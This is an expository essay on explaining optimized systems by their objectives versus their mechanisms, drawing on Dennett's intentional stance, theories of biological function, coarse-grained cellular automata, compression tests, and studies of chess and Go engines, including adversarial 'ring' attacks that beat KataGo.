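# Explaining optimized systems by their objectives rather than their mechanisms

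## What an objective explains and what a mechanism explains

People can explain what a system does by its mechanism or by its objective. The mechanism is the system's parts and the causal steps by which they produce its behavior. The objective, or goal, is the quantity or result that people take the system to maximize or bring about. A biologist cites reproductive success to explain why a bird lays four eggs and not seven, and an economist cites profit to explain why a shop raises its prices. Neither has to trace the bird's hormones or the shop's internal emails. Philosophers call explanation by objective teleological, and it goes back to Aristotle, who held that a full account of a thing includes its purpose.

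Explanation by objective is best suited to optimized systems, which are systems shaped by a process such as design, training, natural selection or competition to produce some results rather than others. A landslide has a mechanism but no objective, while a chess program has both, so it is a good example for showing what each kind of explanation does.

### One chess move, three explanations

Suppose a chess program moves its rook to a square where a pawn can take it. Three different explanations of the move can all be true. An electrical engineer could say that current flowed through certain transistors and produced a particular pattern of voltages at the output. A programmer could say that the program's search routine examined a few million continuations, scored the position at the end of each, and returned the move with the best score. A chess player would say that if the pawn takes the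 rook, it opens the file in front of the opponent's king and checkmate follows in three moves.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named these approaches in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess computer as his example. From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one ignores what the computer is made of and assumes that each functional part, whether a transistor or a whole routine, does its job. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asks which move would be most rational given its goals, the rules of the game and its information. Dennett did not think this required settling whether the computer "really" has beliefs. One can speak instead of an information store and goal specifications and make the same predictions.

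The design and intentional stances save work by assuming more. Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks. Intentional predictions fail then too, and also when the design is poor, because they assume that the machine will find the best move. Dennett therefore called them "very precarious" and expected them to be useful where there is some reason to assume a near-optimal design and the other two stances are impractical. The best chess computers of 1971 already met both conditions. According to Dennett, even their designers could no longer predict their moves from the program, and tracing the physics, though possible in principle, would take an absurd amount of labor.

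Dennett matched the stance to the job, assigning the intentional stance to a chess engine's opponent, the design stance to the person redesigning the engine, and the physical stance to the person repairing it. The aim of winning explains why the engine moved its rook to one square rather than a safer one, and the same explanation would hold for a different engine, on different hardware, that played the same move. It doesn't explain how the engine found the move or why the search took eleven seconds, and it can't predict what will happen when a memory chip fails. Dennett noted that an intentional prediction doesn't assume any particular design, so its success can't confirm one. He compared talk of goals and messages to a loan of intelligence, because it assumes a competence that somebody must eventually explain by mechanism. A psychologist has to provide that explanation, but a chess opponent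 may never need it.

### Stated, selecting and pursued objectives

"The system's objective" can mean three different things. The stated objective is what the designers say they want. The selecting objective is what the shaping process rewarded. The pursued objective is the objective that best predicts the finished system's behavior, including in new conditions.

A very small computer is enough to show that the three differ. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram searched tiny Turing machines for those that add one to a number. Turing machines are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time. One machine gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14, but for 15 it gives 20 instead of 16. It also fails for 31, 47, and every other number whose last four binary digits are all ones.

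Suppose an engineer wants a machine that adds one, tries out candidates on the inputs 0 to 14, and keeps any that pass. The stated objective is to add one to any number. The selecting objective is to give fifteen correct answers. The pursued objective of the faulty machine is to add one unless the number ends in four binary ones. Wolfram counted 8,934 machines of the same size that add one correctly to every number, and the engineer's test cannot distinguish the faulty machine from any of them. None of the three objectives explains the error. Explaining it requires looking at the mechanism, as Wolfram did with a similar machine that first fails at 7. On its way back along the tape, that machine's head makes a few extra movements and overwrites digits that it should have left alone.

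### Why exact detail can be out of reach when a coarser description is not

Tracing the mechanism can settle such questions, but it sometimes takes a lot of work, and in some cases there may be no shortcut. For an idealized planet, a formula gives the position after any number of orbits, so nobody has to step through them. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such formula. He called this computational irreducibility, meaning that no method finds the outcome much faster than running the process itself. Even someone with complete knowledge of the rules and the starting state would still have to go through the steps, though a faster computer would shorten the wait.

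The standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns one of two new colors to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some soon produce a blank row or a repeating pattern. Others, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random for as long as anyone has run them.

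Two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether irreducibility also rules out a rougher description. Their method was to group the cells into blocks of N and to choose a projection P, which turns each block into a single coarse cell and throws the rest of the information away. They then looked for a second automaton B that satisfies, for every starting row x,

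P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x))

where A^N stands for N steps of the original rule A. Running the full system for N steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and running B for one step. Someone who cares only about the blurred picture can then forget A and run B.

Rule 146 shows why this is useful. Its fine pattern looks random. But if we group the cells into blocks of three and color a coarse cell black only when all three are black, the coarse automaton is rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. A solid black region therefore loses one block from each end at every coarse step. We can work out that a stretch of 101 black blocks will be gone after 51 coarse steps, or 153 steps of the original rule, without simulating the fine pattern.

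Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 elementary rules and found a coarse description for 240 of them. A coarse rule can be as complicated as the rule it replaces, so this does not mean they made 240 unpredictable systems predictable. Only one elementary rule, rule 110, was known to be irreducible, and its predictable coarse version carries almost no information. Rule 110 never generates the five-cell pattern 01010, so a projection that marks only that pattern gives a row that is blank after one step and stays blank. The coarse version of rule 146 is informative, but nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. To show that a provably irreducible system can have an informative coarse description, Israeli and Goldenfeld had to construct an automaton whose cells run rule 110 and rule 128 side by side. Ignoring the rule 110 half of each cell leaves a predictable system.

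The 16 rules without a known coarse version include rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the exhaustive search for elementary coarse versions from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven, and still found none for these 16. They pointed out that there is no general method for proving that one rule can't be coarse-grained into another at any block size. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), a follow-up to their earlier work, Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. If they are right, the 16 rules may just need bigger blocks than anyone has searched.

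An objective is one kind of coarse description. Wolfram, again in *A New Kind of Science*, observed that when we say a system has a purpose, we summarize some part of what it does, and that a simple purpose does not require simple behavior. Wolfram's work on bugs includes a cellular automaton that doubles its input, starting with a block of n colored cells and ending with 2n. In between, it produces a pattern that looks random, and the number of steps before it settles varies irregularly around 9n. Wolfram could still show that it always settles, because a border confines the changing region and keeps shrinking it until nothing is left to change. Knowing that the automaton doubles its input lets us predict its final state exactly, but little about the steps it takes to get there.

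None of this guarantees that a complicated system has a useful coarse description, much less that the description will be a goal. That a chess engine is irreducible in the strict sense is a conjecture, because irreducibility is hard to prove even for one-line rules. The case for describing the engine by its goal is practical. The predictions are right often enough to be worth making, and they are far shorter than a full record of the moves. A compression test measures this saving in length.

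### A goal that predicts and a goal that shaped the system

So far we have used the objective only to predict. People often use objectives to make a stronger claim, about causes. When they say that hearts are for pumping blood, they mean that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

Larry Wright put this claim at the center of the philosophical debate in 1973. According to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), much of the philosophical work on the subject over the next twenty years refined Wright's idea. On Wright's analysis, a creature does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) objected that Wright never explained this "because". Wright denied that it was shorthand for what similar things had done in the past. Millikan could not see how one present fact could cause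 another, and appealed to history instead. Very roughly, on her account, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and it exists because they did. A thing can also derive its function from the device that produced it.

The appeal to history explains how a purpose can go unfulfilled. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because its ancestors' hearts helped produce it by pumping. An account based only on what the organ can do now cannot easily explain why it counts as a defective heart. But the appeal to history has a strange implication. If a cosmic accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would beat, but on Millikan's account the beating would have no function, because the heart would lack the necessary history. Many readers take this as a refutation. Millikan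 compared the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive competent people.

The double shows that the two claims are distinct, whether or not Millikan is right. We can predict the double's behavior just as we would the original's. Either will step out of the way of a bus, and Dennett held that the intentional stance works regardless of a system's origin. Only the claim about history is true of one and false of the other.

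A self-play engine supports both claims. It learns by playing against versions of itself, and its training reinforces whatever led to wins. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) ran a toy version of this process. He started with a machine with four internal states that always lost a matching game against a fixed opponent. He made random changes to the machine and kept each one that did not lower its average payoff, until it reached the maximum score. In another run, closer to self-play, two machines took turns mutating against each other, and the lead passed back and forth. Winning describes what these machines came to do and partly explains their structure, because the procedure discarded every change that lowered their scores. But it also kept changes that made no difference to the score, so some features may be there by chance. The historical claim therefore holds for a machine's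 overall play but needs separate evidence for any particular feature.

Millikan's account does not fit a trained engine neatly, because training usually adjusts one set of numbers and does not breed copies. The engine can still derive its function from the training program, whose own function is to produce winning play. Another option is to drop the requirement of copying, as Justin Garson's generalized theory does. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* compares Garson's theory with Millikan's.

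A market may support only the predictive claim. If drought halves the wheat harvest, the price climbs until buyers want no more wheat than sellers have. An economist can predict this by treating the market as if it aimed to match supply with demand. Dennett classed economic prediction as intentional and attributed its success to individual people, who are in general good approximations of an ideal operator in the marketplace. But these people have their own goals. None of them has to want supply to match demand, and past success at matching the two need not have shaped the wheat market. Millikan made the same point about clouds, which produce the rain in the water cycle without having rain as their purpose. Competition may have driven out traders who lost money, but it would have selected traders for profit rather than the market for matching supply with demand. The stronger claim can hold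 for an exchange whose founders designed its auctions to match buyers with sellers.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. A glut of unsold wheat shows that the economist's prediction failed, but it doesn't show that the market is defective unless the market has the right history. By contrast, an engine that throws away a winning position has failed at what its training selected it to do. History also affects how far to trust a prediction, so the engineer who remembers that the tests stopped at 14 has a reason to check 15.

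## Choosing whether to explain the result, the move or the plan

Someone watching a game engine may want to know who will win, why the engine made its last move, or what its plan is for the next few moves. If we know only that the engine plays to win, we can predict the winner well, the next move roughly, and the plan hardly at all. So it helps to decide which of these needs explaining before trying to explain it by the engine's objective.

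### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Knowing a Go program's objective and skill can be enough to predict its results but not its moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo, an open-source program, won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A spectator who knew nothing about Go could have predicted every result by assuming that the program was trying to win and was very good at it, but could not have predicted the moves. Experts have trouble predicting them too. In 2016, the Google DeepMind program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It won their second game, in which it played a move that its own team gave a human a one-in-10,000 chance of playing, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

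Anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, can't predict all of its moves. If they could, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia, names this argument after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed that authors can't write characters smarter than themselves. It calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As we grow more confident of an engine's strength, we become surer that it will win but less sure what it will play next.

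The argument only rules out predicting every move. A club player might foresee most of an engine's moves, including all the obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the two or three they missed. The argument also doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where anyone can learn perfect play. One reader of the Arbital article objected that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but the article only rules out prediction without a machine's help, and a person who carries out the program by hand is doing the machine's computation.

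Vingean uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty about a random process. Suppose a spectator assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Deep Blue's legal moves, so that moves given a 10 percent chance are played 10 percent of the time. A second player picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the random one will soon blunder and lose. A surprising move by the random player is probably a mistake, whereas the spectator should suspect that the same move by Deep Blue is better than it looks.

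Strong Go players have to reason this way. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against the Go program KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou daily Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), noted that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has a follow-up. From a human opponent, the same move might be an oversight.

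Knowing a chess player's goal narrows down the next move but usually leaves several candidates. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) remarked that the intentional stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent of the legal moves". He offered this rough figure while agreeing that chess would be dull if opponents were fully predictable. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so three or four would remain. If all the moves are equally likely, the uncertainty falls from log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, to log₂ 3.5, or about 1.8 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Real moves are not equally likely, so both numbers are upper limits on the uncertainty.

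Removing 3.3 of 5.1 bits is a large reduction for one short assumption, but the remaining uncertainty adds up. Over 40 engine moves, 1.8 bits per move comes to about 72 bits, and the chance of guessing every move correctly is roughly one in 6 × 10²¹. By comparison, someone who is 95 percent sure that the engine will win has less than 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the result. The reduction also depends on which moves the spectator thinks serve the goal. A spectator who had kept only the moves a strong human might choose would probably have ruled out AlphaGo's.

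### Why this move and not that one

Suppose the spectator has narrowed the choice to four moves and the engine plays one of them. Citing the engine's objective of winning is now useless, because it would explain the other three moves equally well. The spectator needs to know how the chosen move differs from the others. Philosophers call this a contrastive explanation, which answers "why P rather than Q?" by citing something that is true of P but not of Q.

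The right explanation of a move depends on which alternative it is being compared with. Suppose a chess engine puts its rook where a pawn can capture it. If someone asks why it didn't choose a safe square, the answer is that only the sacrifice tempts the pawn away and opens the file in front of the opponent's king. If someone asks why it didn't wait until the next move, the open file doesn't explain the timing, because sacrificing the rook a move later would open it too. The explanation might be that the king could have escaped in the meantime. People often leave the alternative unstated, so two correct explanations of the same move can look like a disagreement.

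Press and Golubev built a test for contrastive explanations of chess moves. They took 100 positions from master-level games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and a weaker alternative lost it. The chess engine Stockfish played out several continuations after each move, producing "positive" boards, on which the advantage survived, and "negative" boards, which followed from the weaker move. The researchers gave a language model four boards of each kind and asked it to propose a motif that was true of the positives and false of the negatives. The model wrote the motif as a short program, so the researchers could check it automatically on boards the model had not been given.

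Many differences between two sets of boards are accidental. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives perfectly, but had little to do with why one side stood better. To catch these, Press and Golubev added "nearby negatives", boards that begin with the same good moves as a positive continuation, but where the favored side later makes a weaker move and loses its advantage. The pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly marks the board as a positive. They tested each motif on eight unseen boards of each of the three types and used the lowest of the three accuracies as its generalization score. A motif that is wrong about every nearby negative therefore scores zero, even if it is right about every other board.

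Eight language models scored an average of 0.079 when Press and Golubev asked them for motifs. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 was just that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Press and Golubev then tried a method called BinProp, in which a model first builds a library of motifs, keeping those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" was true of 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks motifs from the library that are useful in general and fit the boards at hand. The average rose to 0.235, and every model improved.

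A score of 0.235 is still low. Tossing a coin for each of the 24 boards would average about 0.35, because it would get roughly half of every group right. A real motif tends to hold on all of a set of similar boards or on none, so it can get a whole group wrong, which is enough to make its score very low. The improvement is therefore better evidence than the absolute score. Press and Golubev also found that when sets of motifs were combined into a simple position evaluator, higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which move was better.

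The preference for BinProp was less clear among chess masters. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and chose BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 responses. The 95 percent confidence interval is 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the masters may have had no real preference. When two masters judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 percent of the time.

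Even a motif that generalizes perfectly would explain only why the move is good. Press and Golubev note that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish may have chosen a move that restricts the enemy king because the continuations it examined led to favorable positions, without representing the idea of restricting the king anywhere.

### Explaining a plan

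A plan has to cover moves the opponent has not made yet. In game theory, a complete strategy assigns a move to every position where the player might have to move, which is far too much to write out. In a puzzle where the solver moves three times and the opponent twice, 35 possible replies at each turn give 35² = 1,225 lines of play, even if the solver's own moves are fixed. Covering only the opponent's three best replies at each turn reduces this to nine.

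Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested which parts of a plan are worth passing on. Two language models from OpenAI, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, played from 100 puzzles on the chess site Lichess. Some players received no help. Others received either a list of concept words such as "fork", a tree listing Stockfish's move after each of the opponent's three best replies, or a description of that tree in ordinary English. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried three strong replies and continued with whichever one the player answered worst. Stockfish then evaluated the final position, and a formula converted the evaluation into a winning probability. An even position scores 0.5, and being a pawn ahead scores about 0.59.

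| Help given to the player | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Strategy tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Description of the tree, written by o3 | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Stockfish choosing the moves | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Concept words didn't help o3 and helped gpt-oss-120b somewhat. Knowing that a position contains a fork doesn't tell a player which piece to move, or what to do if the opponent avoids the fork. The English description gave most of the benefit of the tree, and its length grew much more slowly as the researchers added replies. Some trees with six replies at each turn were too long for o3's context window.

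This scoring method applies Vinge's Principle. If a description let a player recover all of the engine's moves, that player would score as well as the engine, so the remaining gap shows how much the description left out or the player failed to use. The two columns show that the gap depends on the player as well as the description, so Cui and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how well a description works for a particular kind of reader.

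They also recruited 30 university students to play puzzles from a chess manual. Against three replies per turn, the students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the manual's explanations and 0.513 with descriptions by o3, while Stockfish scored 0.722. When the opponent always played the single best reply, the students scored 0.573 with the manual and 0.604 with o3's descriptions. Both gaps between the manual and o3's descriptions are small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 0.13. When o3 played using its own descriptions, it showed a similar but larger drop, from 0.722 against the best reply, which matched Stockfish, to 0.619 against three. The descriptions covered the expected line better than the side lines, so a test that follows only the expected line will overrate them.

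A newer approach trains one system to both play and explain. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model to a strong chess network. The resulting system, QUEEN, recommends a move and gives the expected continuation and the reasons in prose. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in online blitz games. This makes its moves worth considering, but a strong move can come with a bad reason. Language models judged the coherence of the explanations, but in the student experiment a language model and human players benefited most from different texts.

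### When a program that plays to win loses

Even a prediction of who wins can be wrong if it is based only on a program's goal of winning. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its neural network but not see the network's internal settings. Training the opponent took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

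In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it until it touches no empty point. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. A visit is one step of the search through possible continuations. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

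The attacker lost to amateurs, so it was not a better Go player overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

KataGo's developers began retraining it in December 2022, starting a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against a retrained network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defenses and trained new attackers against each: longer training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defense, and a different kind of neural network.

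| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers and amounts of search, so they don't form a trend. The defenses made some attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 percent when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 percent at 4,096. Still, every defended program lost to some new version of the ring attack. Another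 attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, inducing it to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

KataGo's behavior is easier to explain as a mistake about the position than as a sign that it was not really playing to win. The assumption of good judgment failed, so we can repair the intentional description by adding the false belief that a ring of stones is safe when it isn't. Anyone who knows about this belief can predict the loss and bring it about. But nobody could have deduced the belief from the goal. Finding it took a search for opponents that KataGo had never met, because its training rewarded winning against itself, and a program that shares the false belief is unlikely to exploit it.

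The repaired description also doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges rings, which is a question about mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a ring position and on a board that differed by one stone, and found strong differences in a few channels of a single layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighborhoods, learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer's defeat counts against the suggestion, and they now suspect that self-play training is the cause, though they have not ruled out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer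 and found that it handled such long-range patterns better.

KataGo has since changed design. Its update log records the first official release with transformer support in July 2026 and a switch to transformers for self-play from late August. According to the log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient, but it gives no results against ring attacks. Greater strength in ordinary games is poor evidence that they resist these attacks, since the 2022 network was also very strong in ordinary games.

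The forecast that KataGo will win can also fail against ordinary play if the terms are uneven. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* covers Shin's match win in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by simplifying the opening and protecting his lead. The newspaper's account mentions no ring trick. A prediction that KataGo will win should therefore specify the handicap, the time limits and whether the opponent has trained against KataGo's weaknesses.

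## Testing whether a goal description compresses behavior

A goal compresses a system's behavior if the goal and the corrections it needs are together shorter than a full record of that behavior. For a chess engine, the full record is a list of every move it has played. "It plays to win" is shorter, but it leaves out most of the detail and is sometimes wrong, so we have to add the length of the corrections before comparing it with the list. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett used this kind of compression to decide whether a pattern is real. He began with pictures made of dots, where the reduction in length is easy to calculate.

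### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program drew every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, and then added random noise. Without the noise, a frame would show five black bars, a pattern he named "bar code". In the cleanest frame only a few dots were wrong, and in the noisiest nobody could see the bars.

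One way to send a frame is to list the color of every dot in turn. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits whatever the frame looks like. Another is to send the words "bar code" followed by the exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The number of bits needed for the exceptions depends on how we encode them. We can list the position of each wrong dot, using 10 bits per position because 2^10 = 1,024 is enough to number all 900. This works at 1 percent noise, but at 25 percent it takes far more bits than the bit map. A better method is to mark each dot in order as right or wrong, using short codes for common combinations. At 25 percent noise, for example, both dots in a pair are right 9/16 of the time. If we give that case a 1-bit code, one of the two mixed cases a 2-bit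 code, and the remaining two cases 3-bit codes, the average is 759 bits per frame.

Information theory sets a limit that no code can beat on average. If each dot is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the limit in bits per dot is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Noise | Expected wrong dots | Cost of listing their positions | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
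| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to state the pattern. At 25 percent noise, "bar code" correctly predicts about three in four dots but shortens the message by less than a fifth, because guessing would get about half of them right. At 50 percent noise it saves nothing, and stating the pattern makes the message slightly longer than the bit map.

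Dennett also ruled out a way of cheating, in which the sender names the noisiest frame "F" and transmits only that letter. A general system needs a name for every possible 900-dot frame, and those names would be 900 bits long. Similarly, someone who explains each surprising move by inventing a special desire for it has only renamed the moves, so the length of the goal description has to include every added desire.

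For a chess engine, the data are moves instead of dots. Using the rough figures given earlier, assuming the goal of winning shortens the record of a 40-move game from about 205 bits to about 72. But we also have to count the bits needed to state the goal and a method for finding good moves. If the method took 100,000 bits to write down, the total description would be longer than the plain record for one game, but shorter after about 750 games. Formal measures of goal-directedness allow more careful comparisons of this kind.

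### Two bettors

Two people can find different patterns in the same dots and both be right to use them. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a pattern called bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown has noticed some order in Jones's errors and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it can't be an illusion, because betting on it is making him rich.

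Suppose Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time and each bet wins or loses a dollar. He gains 50 cents per bet on average, while Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs to calculate one, he earns a dollar for every 90 cents Brown earns.

We can make the same comparison in bits. At a 5 percent error rate, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits per frame, 472 fewer than Jones's 730. Brown's whole description of one frame is shorter if his pattern takes less than 472 extra bits to state. Over ten frames, that limit rises to 4,720 extra bits. More data favors the complicated pattern because Brown states it only once. However, the length of the message doesn't include the calculations he has to do for every bet.

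The choice between them depends on how much behavior the description has to cover, how serious mistakes would be and how much time there is to calculate. Scientists make the same trade-off. Dennett's examples include engineers who use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, and economists who assume traders are perfectly rational and have perfect information.

### A chess computer built in the Game of Life

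Dennett used the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway, to move from describing dots to describing goals. Each cell on its grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbors among the eight around it stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off.

Some small groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" travels diagonally, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. In principle, one could combine such groups into a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide.

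Suppose a machine built in Conway's Game of Life is playing chess against itself and we want to predict its next move. We could predict it with certainty by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or very roughly 10¹⁸ updates. We could track gliders and eaters instead of individual cells, but the prediction could then fail if stray debris breaks part of the machine. If we describe the machine by its symbols and internal states, we can follow the program without tracking gliders. Finally, we can treat the machine as a chess player and work out the best move in our heads. This adds the risk that the program plays badly, and we need a key showing which stream of gliders stands for which chess move.

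The starting position and Conway's rule already determine every later state of the grid, so they are a very short description of its whole history. Unlike the patterns in the dot frames, knowing that the machine plays to win doesn't shorten the description. It saves the work of running the rule, but loses nearly all the detail. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross took account of this in 2007 by defining a real pattern using "logical depth", a measure concerned with computing time as well as length. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) quotes and criticizes their definition.

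The Game of Life can also mislead. Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the cells are the only evidence that a glider exists, whereas scientists can usually detect a real thing in several independent ways. Temperature, for instance, shows up in many contexts besides the behavior of gases.

### Whether the goals are really there

Talk of beliefs and desires predicts people's behavior well, but philosophers disagree about why. Dennett compared five positions on this question. The dispute also covers goals, which are desires in this sense.

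Jerry Fodor held the strongest form of realism about beliefs and desires. He thought they were real only if the brain contained matching structures, which he took to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On his view, the orderly pattern exists in the head, and slips and accidents blur it in behavior, much as Dennett's program produced clean bars and then added noise.

Dennett answered with a second set of frames. The program scattered black dots most thickly around five positions along each row, so that the bars faded into white. It then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the majority color. The stray dots disappeared and fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step in the program drew a bar. Visible order in behavior is therefore weak evidence of matching order in the mechanism. Dennett had already said in *True Believers* (1981) that some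 loose version of the language of thought would probably prove correct, but that this claim needed its own evidence.

Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that beliefs can be real without being separate objects in the head. He compared two interpretations of one person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought two interpretations could also differ in what they predict. Suppose Jones and Brown each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Their predictions usually agree, but sometimes one expects her to order steak and the other lobster. Each is right some of the time, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett held that there might then be no further fact about whose theory described her real desires.

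The mathematical paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and also accepts that there are generally many ways to do so. Dennett expected this ambiguity to be negligible in practice for human beings. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, where the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense.

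Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the minds of the people who saw it. As Dennett reads him, Rorty could say that talk about beliefs and desires seems to succeed because people who talk this way encourage one another. Dennett replied that astrologers also see patterns and encourage one another, but that people have got rich only by selling astrology, not by betting on it. This reply works well when predictions are definite enough to lose a bet, but less well when an explanation of someone's motives would fit whatever the person did.

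Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires. Dennett called this a hunch. He argued that neuroscience will eventually predict some of what we now treat as noise, but that few people will be tempted to switch to a description nearly as long as the bit map. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this misses Churchland's aim of a complete account. Someone with that aim has no reason to accept errors to save effort. Champagne himself objects that no science meets this standard. Newton's laws, for example, compress the positions of the planets by leaving out most facts about them.

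Physics offers another reason not to dismiss goals merely because something more basic underlies them. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) proposes counting a pattern as real when theories that include it explain and predict well. He argues that if we treated water as only a convenient way of talking about atoms, the same reasoning would leave nothing real that scientists have ever studied, because atoms rest on deeper physics and so do the theories beneath them.

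McAllister rejects all such tests. Any data set can be described as any pattern we choose plus a remainder, and whether one pattern compresses the data best depends partly on the remainder. If a faulty cable garbled most of a chess engine's moves before they reached the board, the engine would still be playing to win, but that goal might no longer compress the moves on the board. McAllister concludes that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are.

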